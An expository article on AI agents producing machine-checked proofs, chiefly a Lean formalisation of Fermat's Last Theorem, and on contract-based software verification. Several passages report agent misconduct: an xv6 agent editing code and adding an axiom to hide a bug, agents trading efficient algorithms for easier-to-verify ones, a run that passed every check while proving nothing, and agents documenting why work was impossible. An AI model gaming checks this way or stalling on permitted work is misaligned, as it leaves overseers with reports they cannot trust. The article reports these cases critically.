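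Anthropic's account of the run describes several cases in which agents caught a false statement. On the ninth day, agents discovered at 10:10 a.m. that one statement was false. By 12:54 p.m. they had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the eleventh and last day, one agent approved a false lemma in review. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about, "before anyone wrote a proof against it".

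That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had assumed that if r times f equals r times g, then f equals g. This is true when r is an ordinary nonzero number, but not on a clock face, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. The same failure can occur with the geometric objects in the lemma. The reviewer rechecked the argument, agreed that part of the lemma was false as written, and decided to post a correction.

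Anthropic published selected excerpts, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers missed a false statement. A false statement they missed could not have remained in the finished proof, because the kernel would have had to accept a proof of it.

In the work on Huang's theorem, Lean confirmed that the `gotsman_linial` lemma was false. Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof, so nobody had to rely on an agent's judgement before repairing the lemma. A disproof can expose only false statements. If the lemma had been true but too weak, its author would have noticed a problem only when trying to use it.

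### What makes a statement cheap to audit

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is about as easy to check as any major theorem's. It fits on one line and uses only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. As a further check, the project derived Mathlib's version of the statement from its own goal. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), Buzzard's 2026 criteria for accepting a major machine-checked proof include a match with a trusted standard statement.

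Where no standard version exists, two people can formalise the theorem independently and try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This can catch a slip by one of them but not a misunderstanding they share. The attempt can also fail when both versions are right. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations in this way, and their software found proofs of equivalence for 113. Reviewers can test a new definition by proving that it gives the expected result in familiar cases.

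The effort of checking a formal statement depends mostly on how many new definitions somebody has to read. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be to state in Lean. A rating of 1 means Mathlib already has every definition, and 5 means writing the definitions would be a major research project. Only 40 papers received a 1, while 130 received a 3 or higher. In some fields, the paper is unclear. A "solution" of a differential equation can mean several things, and papers do not always specify which, so Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask the authors.

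The length of a proof has little effect on how much work it takes to check that the formal statement says what was meant. Several of the theorems Browning and colleagues formalised are about finite groups and have elementary statements, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose own proof takes more than ten thousand pages. If someone formalises one of those proofs, readers will themselves need to check only the short statement and its definitions.

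## AI agents as contributors

In August 2026, AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents produced nearly all of the 13 million lines of Lean that prove it. This is the largest Lean proof so far, and no person has read it all. Organisers could accept it because they had checked its parts separately and then checked the whole. Isolating the parts made this possible, but it also left a proof that is hard to read, maintain or reuse.

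### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University built the Prove2Me platform, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. Dozens of agents started work in the early hours of 7 August. They wrote statements, reviewed one another's and proved them.

The agents followed a 1995 account of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline, it goes like this:

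1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. These numbers define a Frey curve, an elliptic curve with very unusual properties.
2. By a theorem of Mazur's, the symmetries of certain points on the curve do not split into simpler parts.
3. By Wiles's argument, which starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, the curve is modular. It therefore corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function.
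4. By a theorem of Ribet's, there must then be a modular form of a particularly simple type. No such form exists, so the numbers a, b and c cannot exist either.

The agents worked on all the branches at once. According to Anthropic's timeline, on the first day they proved that certain primes exist, a fact used near the end of Wiles's argument. They finished the part about Mazur's theorem on the fifth day, the central step of Ribet's argument on the eighth, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem on the last morning. At 10 p.m. on 17 August an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds the platform had marked as proved everything that depended on it, including Ribet's theorem, the rest of Wiles's argument and Fermat's Last Theorem.

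The agents often overestimated how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step in two hours and sixteen minutes that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part.

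By the end, the platform held about 30,300 proved theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are program-generated boilerplate. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

### What people contributed

People did little during the run apart from writing the goal. Peng sometimes set priorities, with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and team members occasionally offered encouragement.

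People contributed to the project in other ways. Wiles, Taylor, Ribet and many others had found the proof and written it up, so the agents did not have to discover the main ideas. Volunteers had built Mathlib. The opening steps follow the blueprint of Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and from the earlier formalisation for regular primes. Peng and his colleagues had designed the platform that let the agents work together.

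### Why the early attempts failed

Claude's first attempts at the theorem failed. The agents made some progress, but Anthropic reports that they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab that Peng's group belongs to, reports that they also duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

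A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent on a long task gradually loses the details of its earlier work. A person returning to a project after a week away can ask a colleague what happened, but dozens of agents that all lose details this way cannot rely on one another's memories.

Prove2Me moved that memory into a shared dependency graph. An agent could look up which statements were open and what each was for, choose one, and work on it without knowing the project's history. It could also search plain-language descriptions of the theorems for something to reuse. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files made Lean's checks faster.

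The graph also helped agents plan. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take a few days. It traced the lemma's dependencies and found that they included Ribet's theorem, listed in the plan as months of work. The lemma covered a large class of curves, but the goal required only the special case of the Frey curve, for which there was a shortcut.

The graph very probably helped the agents succeed, but nobody ran the same agents with and without it. The successful run also had a new harness, the software that launches the agents and gives them their tools, and Anthropic does not say that the early attempts used the same model. Its account therefore does not support The Next Web's conclusion that the coordination platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success.

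### From "proved" to a proof of the whole

Shortly after the platform marked the theorem as proved, someone on the team asked in the group's chat whether it was fully formalised. An agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

Caution was justified because Prove2Me checks each proof separately. Lean had so far accepted nearly 30,000 conditional proofs, but only the platform's own record of citations linked them. A bug in that record could have allowed a circular citation or matched a proof to the wrong statement without causing any individual check to fail.

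The recheck had several stages, each of which removed something that people would otherwise have had to trust:

1. On the morning after the run, the team downloaded all 29,511 theorems and recompiled them outside the platform. They no longer had to trust the platform's verdicts on single proofs, but they still depended on a program to confirm that the pieces fitted together.
2. The next day they built the entire tree as one Lean project. Now Lean itself looked up every citation. The build fails if a `sorry` remains anywhere or if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three.
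3. They ran comparator on the released files. It confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and put the whole proof through Lean's kernel again from scratch.
4. They ran the independent kernel nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster. It accepted every definition and proof.

An agent had predicted that removing duplicates for the single build would take about a week. The team did it in a day, which is reassuring because any mismatched pieces would have appeared at this stage.

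Buzzard then tested the proof himself. A stranger had emailed him about an "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem", and he had taken the sender for a crank. Number theorists have received false proofs of this theorem for generations, and finding the mistake in one can take days of close reading. Because this proof was written in Lean, Buzzard could instead compile the code and run the standard checking tool.

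He also looked for signs of cheating, because Lean's developers had fixed two kernel bugs only weeks before. He had an agent list every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he read all of the roughly 100 lines. They defined a tactic that the agents had used for convenience. The Next Web reports that he concluded a hack is extremely unlikely, partly because the code clearly develops the mathematics that the proof requires. Exploiting a bug would not have required most of that mathematics.

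### A textbook and its merge queue

An earlier project organised its agents more like a software company. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Meta set Claude Opus 4.5 to work on a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebraic methods to study counting problems. The group chose 340 definitions and theorems as targets, and the agents formalised all of them in a week, in about 130,000 lines of Lean.

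The agents shared one code base and had different jobs. "Sketchers" translated a chapter's definitions and theorems into Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs, "provers" filled in the proofs, and "maintainers" fixed problems that others reported. Two more agents reviewed each change, one for its mathematics and one for the quality of its code.

Every approved change then waited in a single queue to join the main version. The changes that went in ahead of it often made it incompatible with that version, and the agent had to repair it and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed a report of the problem instead. The system then launched maintainers to deal with these reports, and their work added more changes to the queue.

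Of about 30,000 agent runs, fewer than one in eight changed the main version. Thousands ended because the agent was waiting for someone else's work. Gloeckle and colleagues had no dependency graph to show which tasks were ready, and they recommend adding one. Their diagnosis supports Anthropic's explanation of its own early failures, since a separate group with a different system reached the same conclusion.

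Definitions caused the most serious problems. Agents working on different chapters defined the same type of partition three times, and a maintainer's attempt to introduce a shared version temporarily added a fourth. Agents also wrote two definitions of a more complicated operation, the Bender–Knuth involution, and both were wrong. They proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a faulty definition. When a lemma didn't hold, they left comments and counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem to its source. People had to interrupt the run several times and start agents specifically to investigate what was blocking progress.

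Gloeckle and colleagues noticed that strict procedures produced "LLM bureaucrats", agents that carefully documented why their work was impossible instead of doing it. Under looser procedures, agents took more initiative but duplicated more work. In one case, agents ignored their instructions and began developing a whole theory to prove a domino-tiling formula that the book only cites.

### Six agents or thirty thousand

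Small groups on Prove2Me have finished projects of similar size. Chen and colleagues list four completed between mid-June and the end of July 2026. The table also includes the Meta textbook and the Fermat proof for comparison.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook, Meta) | 130,000 | 30,000 runs | 7 | About $100,000 |
| Bandit algorithms (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
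| Linear optimisation (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Dozens | 11 | Not published |

The $100,000 and $400 figures are not comparable, so they don't show that Prove2Me made formalisation 250 times cheaper. The $100,000 is an estimate of what Meta's agents would have cost at per-token prices. The $400 is the price of two people's monthly subscriptions, which is a poor indication of how much computing their agents used. The numbers of agents are not comparable either, since Meta counted every run, while Chen and colleagues counted the agents involved in a mission, including any subagents a user launched.

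Meta also used an older model, Opus 4.5, while the Prove2Me missions used newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In every row, better models were paired with better organisation, and the mathematics was different each time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the organisation using their figures. To do so, someone would have to give the same model the same textbook twice, once with a shared code base and once with Prove2Me.

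The missions at least show that a large formalisation no longer needs a large organisation. In another small test, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Their agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. By September the platform had 186 missions open to anyone with an agent.

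The Fermat run was expensive. The Next Web estimated its cost at $300,000 by multiplying the run's six billion output tokens by the public price of a similar model. That leaves out the text the agents read. In Meta's run, reading accounted for about $86,000 of the estimated $100,000. If the Fermat agents read and wrote in the same proportions, the run would have cost around $2 million at public prices. Anthropic has not published the amount of input, and its own costs were presumably lower. Buzzard, who received £1 million for five years, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than that.

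### The price of isolation

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the Imperial project's code and explain what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude's answer lists many defects, most of them as simple counts that anyone can check against the published files.

Many of them follow from the decision to prove each theorem in isolation. An agent that needs a small fact can prove it in its own file, but other agents can cite only that file's main theorem, not its helper lemmas. Another agent that needs the same fact therefore has to prove it again or copy it. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines are copies, and one basic lemma occurs in more than 300 files.

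Prove2Me has rules meant to prevent this. Agents should search before they post a new theorem, and a contributor earns credit when other people's proofs import a statement they proposed. But these rules apply only to the theorems on the platform, not to the helper lemmas, which outnumber them by about 18 to 1.

Isolation also made the proof fragile. Lean's automation depends on what a file imports, so a proof that works with one set of imports may fail with another. To keep each proof's surroundings fixed, a program added long preambles to the files to switch off parts of the automation. These preambles make up 31% of the proof's bytes. Even so, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 main proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repair.

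The proof also takes a lot of computation to check. Lean normally stops a proof that exceeds a set limit on computation. About 11,700 files raise this limit, some to 2,000 times the default, and others remove it. Mathlib has five such exceptions, each for a single definition or proof. A full build of the proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib's.

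The agents' restricted versions of the major theorems also limit reuse. A number theorist who wanted to use Ribet's theorem for something else would have to formalise the general version.

None of these defects casts doubt on the result. A lemma proved 300 times is still proved, and a file that breaks under a new version of Lean remains valid under the old one. The defects matter to people who want to build on the proof. Buzzard told Anthropic that machine-written formalisations "are now robust enough to be built upon", and the run supports this in one sense, since agents spent eleven days building on their own earlier work. It does not show that the work can be maintained through years of software upgrades. If agents can easily make the repairs each time, the fragility may be tolerable.

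A shared code base avoids some of this duplication. Meta's agents could see each other's definitions and eventually reduced their four versions of a partition to two, but they had to wait in a merge queue. Prove2Me's agents hardly had to wait for each other, but they left the cleanup for later.

### Why Mathlib cannot take it

Mathlib would be the obvious place for the new mathematics. The agents had to build much that Mathlib lacks, including modular curves, Hecke algebras and Galois representations of modular forms, which other number theorists would also need.

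The proof breaks Mathlib's strict rules about form. Mathlib limits files to 1,500 lines, and over 900 of the proof's files are longer, compared with only two of Mathlib's own. Mathlib also requires an explanatory comment for every definition and major theorem. The published proof has none because Anthropic removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Agents could probably fix problems like these.

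The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. Mathlib had more than 2,600 open pull requests in mid-2026, according to its guidelines, and the backlog had grown further by September. Buzzard, a maintainer, says the library does not currently accept reviews by AI. Human reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. Contributors must disclose any use of a language model, and under the guidelines "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". Nobody could truthfully claim to understand 13 million lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about five years of full-time work just to read the part that is not boilerplate.

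Mathlib's reviewers read code that the kernel has already accepted, mainly to judge whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough, and whether others will be able to find and use it. Somebody may want to cite any lemma in a library, so people have to audit nearly all of it.

Claude suggested that people write the missing parts of Mathlib themselves and use the machine's files for reference. Another option is a separate library with its own rules. Chen and colleagues mention Tau Ceti, a project in which AI writes a library of basic mathematics on top of Mathlib. The Mathlib guidelines recommend a separate repository for projects meant to move quickly.

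### When AI finishes a project that people began

In a Xena blog post headed "Anthropic has beaten me to it", Buzzard congratulated the company and noted that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last theorem left on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalisation challenges, a benchmark that had stood for 20 years. He was less impressed by the formalisation's value to number theory. According to The Next Web, he had already been 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, most of his colleagues were completely sure, and the formalisation "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing".

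He was impressed that agents had formalised thousands of pages of literature from end to end. He now expects mathematicians to formalise new research as they produce it, which would help referees and uncover errors in published work. He also hopes the same techniques will reduce the work of checking mathematics written by language models, which experts now have to do by hand.

The agents borrowed the opening of Buzzard's blueprint but then took an older route instead of finishing it. The sphere-packing project came closer to having AI finish a human plan. Mathematicians had set it up to formalise the solutions, in 8 and 24 dimensions, to the problem of how densely equal balls can fill space. They did the early development, and the company Math, Inc. then completed the project with its Gauss system. Gloeckle and colleagues report that Gauss turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000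 lines of Lean, using an amount of computing that the company has not disclosed.

Many mathematicians want to do the planning themselves. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of students and researchers in which about 82% wanted full or partial human control over a formalisation. Two-thirds wanted to decide the strategy and leave the mechanical work to a machine.

Patel and colleagues built a system for working this way and tested it on a formula for counting partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. A mathematician outlined the proof in ordinary language and sent 28 messages over three sessions, mostly to approve definitions and methods that the system proposed. Only one part needed serious correction, because an agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the intended result. Lean accepted the proof, but someone who knew the plan could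 see that the step contributed nothing.

The same paper mentions a worse case from another system, LeanMarathon. Mathlib lacked the theory the agents needed, and one run produced a result that passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically. Unsupervised agents need a goal that people have read carefully, as the Fermat agents had. An organiser who also follows the plan can notice such failures much earlier.

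### Correctness and understanding

On 11 September 2026, a week after Anthropic published its proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its central claim, that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method.

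The signatories include Maryna Viazovska, who solved the sphere-packing problem in 8 dimensions, and Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, who had each led people to formalise a theorem of their own. The complaint therefore does not come from people who dislike proof assistants.

The objection hardly applies to the Fermat proof. Mathematicians had understood Wiles's methods for thirty years before the agents began, and anyone who wants to learn them can read the 1995 account. The formal proof adds certainty without reducing that understanding. The objection would be stronger if the Lean files were the only proof.

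According to a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow. The post's example is recent work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. Authors traditionally had to explain a proof to persuade other experts. Once Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, they have less reason to hurry with the explanation.

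More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but not all mathematicians share the medallists' concern. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though its proof is spread over thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. It may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

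The comparison with the classification of the finite simple groups is only partly convincing. The people who worked on it wrote for each other, and specialists have read each part of the proof even if nobody has absorbed it all. The Fermat files have machine-generated names and no comments, and according to the project's documentation, the tree "has not been refereed as mathematics". Prove2Me requires agents to explain every proof in ordinary language, but Chen and colleagues still describe extracting insight from machine-written proofs as an open problem.

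One episode from the run suggests that an agent can identify the argument behind a proof from its finished statements. On the sixth day, a human reviewer questioned which of Mazur's arguments the proof used. An agent reread the statements and worked out that it was the 1977 argument, not the better-known 1978 one that mathematicians usually cite for this step. Anthropic has since published a written walk-through of the whole proof. Buzzard still plans to make an interactive guide to the modern proof, as his grant requires, and doubts that Anthropic will make one for him.

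## Software: contracts between components

Programmers can divide a program much as mathematicians divide a proof. Each component has a contract, which plays the role of a lemma's statement. The contract's precondition is what must be true when the component is called, and its postcondition is what must then be true when the component returns. A verifier, a program that checks code against contracts, needs only the component's code, its contract, and the contracts of the components it calls. It doesn't need the code of the called components, just as Lean can check a theorem without the proofs of the lemmas it cites.

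*Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) traces this method to a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare. It also describes Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amazon wrote the authorisation and encryption logic of its cloud service in Dafny and put the Java code generated from it into production.

### Sorting before searching

Hoare's notation {P} A {Q} means that if P is true before program A runs, Q is true when A finishes. His rule for running program B straight after program A is:

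If {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}.

Suppose A sorts a list and B looks for a number in it by binary search. Their contracts might be:

```
sort(a)
  requires: nothing
  ensures:  a is in ascending order and has the same entries as before

search(a, x)
  requires: a is in ascending order
  ensures:  the result is a position of x in a,
            or "absent" if a does not contain x
```

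Binary search looks at an entry near the middle, discards the part that cannot contain x in a sorted list, and repeats. To find 7 in the list 2, 4, 7, 9, it looks at 4, discards 2 and 4, and then finds 7. In the unsorted list 7, 2, 9, 4, it looks at 2, discards 7 and 2, and wrongly reports that 7 is absent. This does not break the contract, because the precondition that the list is sorted was false.

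The sorting routine guarantees the order that the search requires, so by Hoare's rule the combined program works on any list. Different people can write the two routines, and either author can later switch to another algorithm. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives a practical example in which a new decision-making component written in Dafny replaces an older one under the same contract.

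To verify the code inside a component, the programmer usually has to write more than the contract. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) illustrates this with binary search in Dafny. The programmer also writes loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time the program goes round a loop. For binary search, one invariant is that if x is in the list, it is in the part still to be searched.

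According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Dafny can fail to verify a correct program if the invariants are too weak, and it can accept a program whose contract does not state what people wanted. If the sorting contract left out "has the same entries as before", a routine that overwrites every entry with 0 would pass. The search would then correctly find no 7 in the new list, even if the original list had one. This is the same problem as an unfaithful statement in Lean.

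Unlike lemmas, which must not cite each other in a circle, functions may call themselves or each other. A function that does nothing except call itself satisfies any contract in Hoare's original sense, because it never finishes. Dafny therefore requires a quantity that gets smaller with every such call and cannot shrink forever. The numbering of lemmas described earlier rules out circular citations in the same way.

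### What a component leaves alone

A routine could satisfy the search contract above by overwriting the first entry of the list with x and returning that position. To rule this out, the contract must also require that the search leave the list unchanged.

*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that swaps two entries, which another function calls repeatedly to reverse a list. The caller has to know that each call exchanges the two entries and leaves all the others unchanged. The swap function's contract therefore includes a frame condition, a list of the only places in memory that the function may change.

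Frame conditions become difficult when two names can refer to the same place. Suppose p and q are memory addresses, with 1 stored at p and 7 at q. Storing 5 at p leaves the 7 alone only if p and q are different addresses. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to deal with this. They write P ∗ R to mean that P and R are true of separate parts of memory. Their frame rule is:

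If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

In the example, P is "p holds 1", Q is "p holds 5" and R is "q holds 7". The first part of the rule is that the program C turns P into Q. Separation logic also requires C to use only the memory P describes and any new memory C obtains, so it cannot disturb R. C must also not change any program variable that R mentions. An author can therefore write a proof about only the few memory locations a function uses, and the proof remains valid when the function becomes part of a program that uses millions of others.

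### Parts that run at the same time

Hoare's rule assumes that one program finishes before the next begins. If they run at the same time, either can change shared memory between any two steps of the other. In assume–guarantee reasoning, each component's contract specifies what it guarantees as long as its surroundings behave in a certain way. Somebody then has to show that the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions.

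Contracts can be circular, with each component's guarantee depending on the other's. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport gave an example in 1995 of when this is safe. One process keeps copying the number d into c, and another keeps copying c into d. Both numbers start at 0. The first process guarantees that c stays 0 as long as d has been 0 so far, and the second guarantees that d stays 0 as long as c has been. Together they keep both numbers at 0 forever. Neither process can be the first to violate its guarantee, because the other would have had to violate its own earlier.

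The circular argument fails if "stays 0" is changed to "eventually becomes 1", as it did for the two false lemmas that cited each other. If d eventually becomes 1 and stays there, so does c, and the reverse is also true, yet both numbers remain 0. Computer scientists call a property that rules out bad events a safety property, and one that requires something eventually to happen a liveness property. Circular assumptions can work for safety properties because a violation happens at a definite time, but for liveness properties something outside the circle has to start the process.

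In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a designer can also combine the guarantees of several modules, check any additions, and use the result as one module in a larger system. If an outside condition such as a payment provider's access policy changes, the designer can trace which contracts depended on it.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee worked out in the 1990s how to accept programs from untrusted authors. In their method, which Necula named proof-carrying code, the author sends a proof along with the program:

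1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain areas of memory.
2. The author sends machine code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out from the code and the policy exactly which statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker tests the proof against that statement. If it passes, the recipient can run the code without monitoring it.

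The author cannot choose an easier statement to prove, because the recipient's software produces the statement. Comparator protects Lean users similarly, by taking the statement from the organiser's challenge file. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches the program or the altered program is still safe.

Necula and Lee tried this with packet filters, small programs that select network traffic from inside the operating system. Their filters, written in assembly language, ran faster than versions that relied on run-time checks. The proofs covered safe use of memory, but a filter with a valid proof could still select the wrong packets.

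*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that also covers what the program is supposed to compute. An AI agent writes a small component in Dafny for a fixed contract. The submission must not contain assumptions, axioms, outside code or settings that alter verification, and the verifier has two minutes to check it. An accepted program must also produce the right outputs in a test run.

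Dafny requires more trust than Lean because it relies on an automatic solver, Z3, instead of passing an explicit proof to a small kernel. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2026) notes that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has been proved correct, and that people have found bugs in both that undermine their guarantees. The paper presents verified replacements for both that cover part of the language.

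### Two verified operating systems

An operating-system kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel) controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof in Isabelle that the C code of the seL4 kernel meets its specification. The code had 8,700 lines and the proof had about 200,000. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools.

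Klein and colleagues stated that their proof of seL4 assumes the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. Later work removed the need to assume the compiler is correct for some processors by comparing the machine code with the C code. People who call seL4 "proved correct" often leave out the assumptions, but a fault in any part assumed to be correct could break the system without contradicting the theorem.

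Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to help verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Because the proof covers the final machine code, it does not rely on the compiler, though it still relies on Rocq and on a detailed model of the hardware. The project also found a bug in that model.

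The speed is striking compared with seL4's 20 person-years, but the systems differ, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on years of progress in separation logic.

They used that logic to work on one function, processor core or device at a time. For instance, a core that holds a lock owns the memory the lock protects, so the proof can treat that memory as if nothing else were running. But a core may delay its writes, so a fact that is true for one core may not yet be true for another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore had to state shared facts relative to a particular core's view of memory.

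The agents were good at proofs once a function had a clear contract, but bad at finding concepts that would make contracts simple. They first described the file system in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the statements grew so long that the agents could not finish. The researchers made them introduce abstract files and directories, which solved the problem. Another agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug. Without noticing the bug, it modified the code and added an axiom that hid the bug.

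The project's automatic checks list every axiom behind the main theorem. Nobody had to trust most of the contracts that agents wrote for individual functions, because Rocq would not accept the theorem if a contract did not fit neighbouring ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore concentrate on the theorem itself. Under one part of it, if a user types `echo hello world`, the only output is `hello world` or one of several listed errors.

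This is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

### Ariane 5 and the missing precondition

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation unit reused software that had worked well on the smaller Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the maximum and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and steered the rocket off course.

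The conversion had a precondition that the number must fit. Engineers had considered the danger and protected some of the software's conversions against it. They left this one unprotected because the number could not get too large to fit on Ariane 4. But the code did not state the precondition, so the people who reused the code did not have to deal with it.

Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that an explicit contract could have prevented the Ariane 5 accident. A contract would at least have given the Ariane 5 team a specific question to answer. Answering it would have required the rocket's expected trajectory as well as the code, and the official inquiry found that the navigation unit's specification did not include that trajectory.

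A mathematical project can trace everything back to a few axioms. Software that controls a machine also depends on facts about the machine and its surroundings, which no proof assistant can confirm. These facts have to be assumed, like the theorems from the 1980s that Buzzard's project takes as given, but unlike the theorems, they can become false when the machine changes, for example when engineers build a larger rocket.

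### Secrets and deadlines

Some properties can be true of every component and false of the whole. Suppose a secret is the string 1011 and two components share a random string, 0110. One component publishes the random string. The other publishes the sum of the secret and the random string (without carrying, as in the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem), which is 1101. Each published string alone is random, so it reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who has both can add them and recover 1011.

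Contracts like those for sorting and searching describe a single run of a program, but checking secrecy requires comparing several possible runs, because it depends on what an outsider would have observed if the secret had been different. Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that two systems could each satisfy a plausible definition of secrecy and still leak information when connected. He proposed a stricter definition that still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. With a definition like this, people can still prove some secrecy properties one component at a time.

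Tasks that meet their deadlines when run alone can miss them when they share a processor. If two tasks each need 6 milliseconds out of every 10, together they need 12. A designer can give every task a budget and check that the budgets add up to no more than 10. This condition is global but simple. The same method works for memory.

But a task's running time depends on more than its code. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and one task can push another's data out of it, which slows the other task even though its code and contract have not changed. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret by measuring such delays. Later proofs about seL4 show that it keeps information separate under certain configurations, but they do not cover leaks through timing.

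A contract that does not mention speed also gives an author no reason to write fast code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which AI agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents could prove that the new versions met all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms.

### Can AI write contracts that fit together?

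In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on programs made of several functions. They chained together two to five functions from programming exercises, so that the output of one was the input of the next. They translated these programs into Dafny and kept 300 that passed the verifier. Then they deleted the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones, with up to eight attempts per program.

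The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs. The average in the results table is about 1.3%, although the text gives it as 3.69%. For the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs with more complicated connections. In that version, the best score on the original chains was 2%.

An analysis of 900 failures from the 2025 study sorted them as follows:

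| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that do not fit together | 39.2% | A function that adds up digits does not promise a result of at least 0, which the next function requires |
| Code and annotations that disagree | 21.7% | A model inserted the claim that 0 is at least 1 |
| Faulty reasoning about loops and repeated calls | 14.1% | A loop invariant stops being true as the loop runs |
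| Other | 25.0% | Syntax errors and timeouts |

The digit example shows why contracts are hard to write locally. The function was correct, but its author could hardly have known from the code which of its many true properties another function would need.

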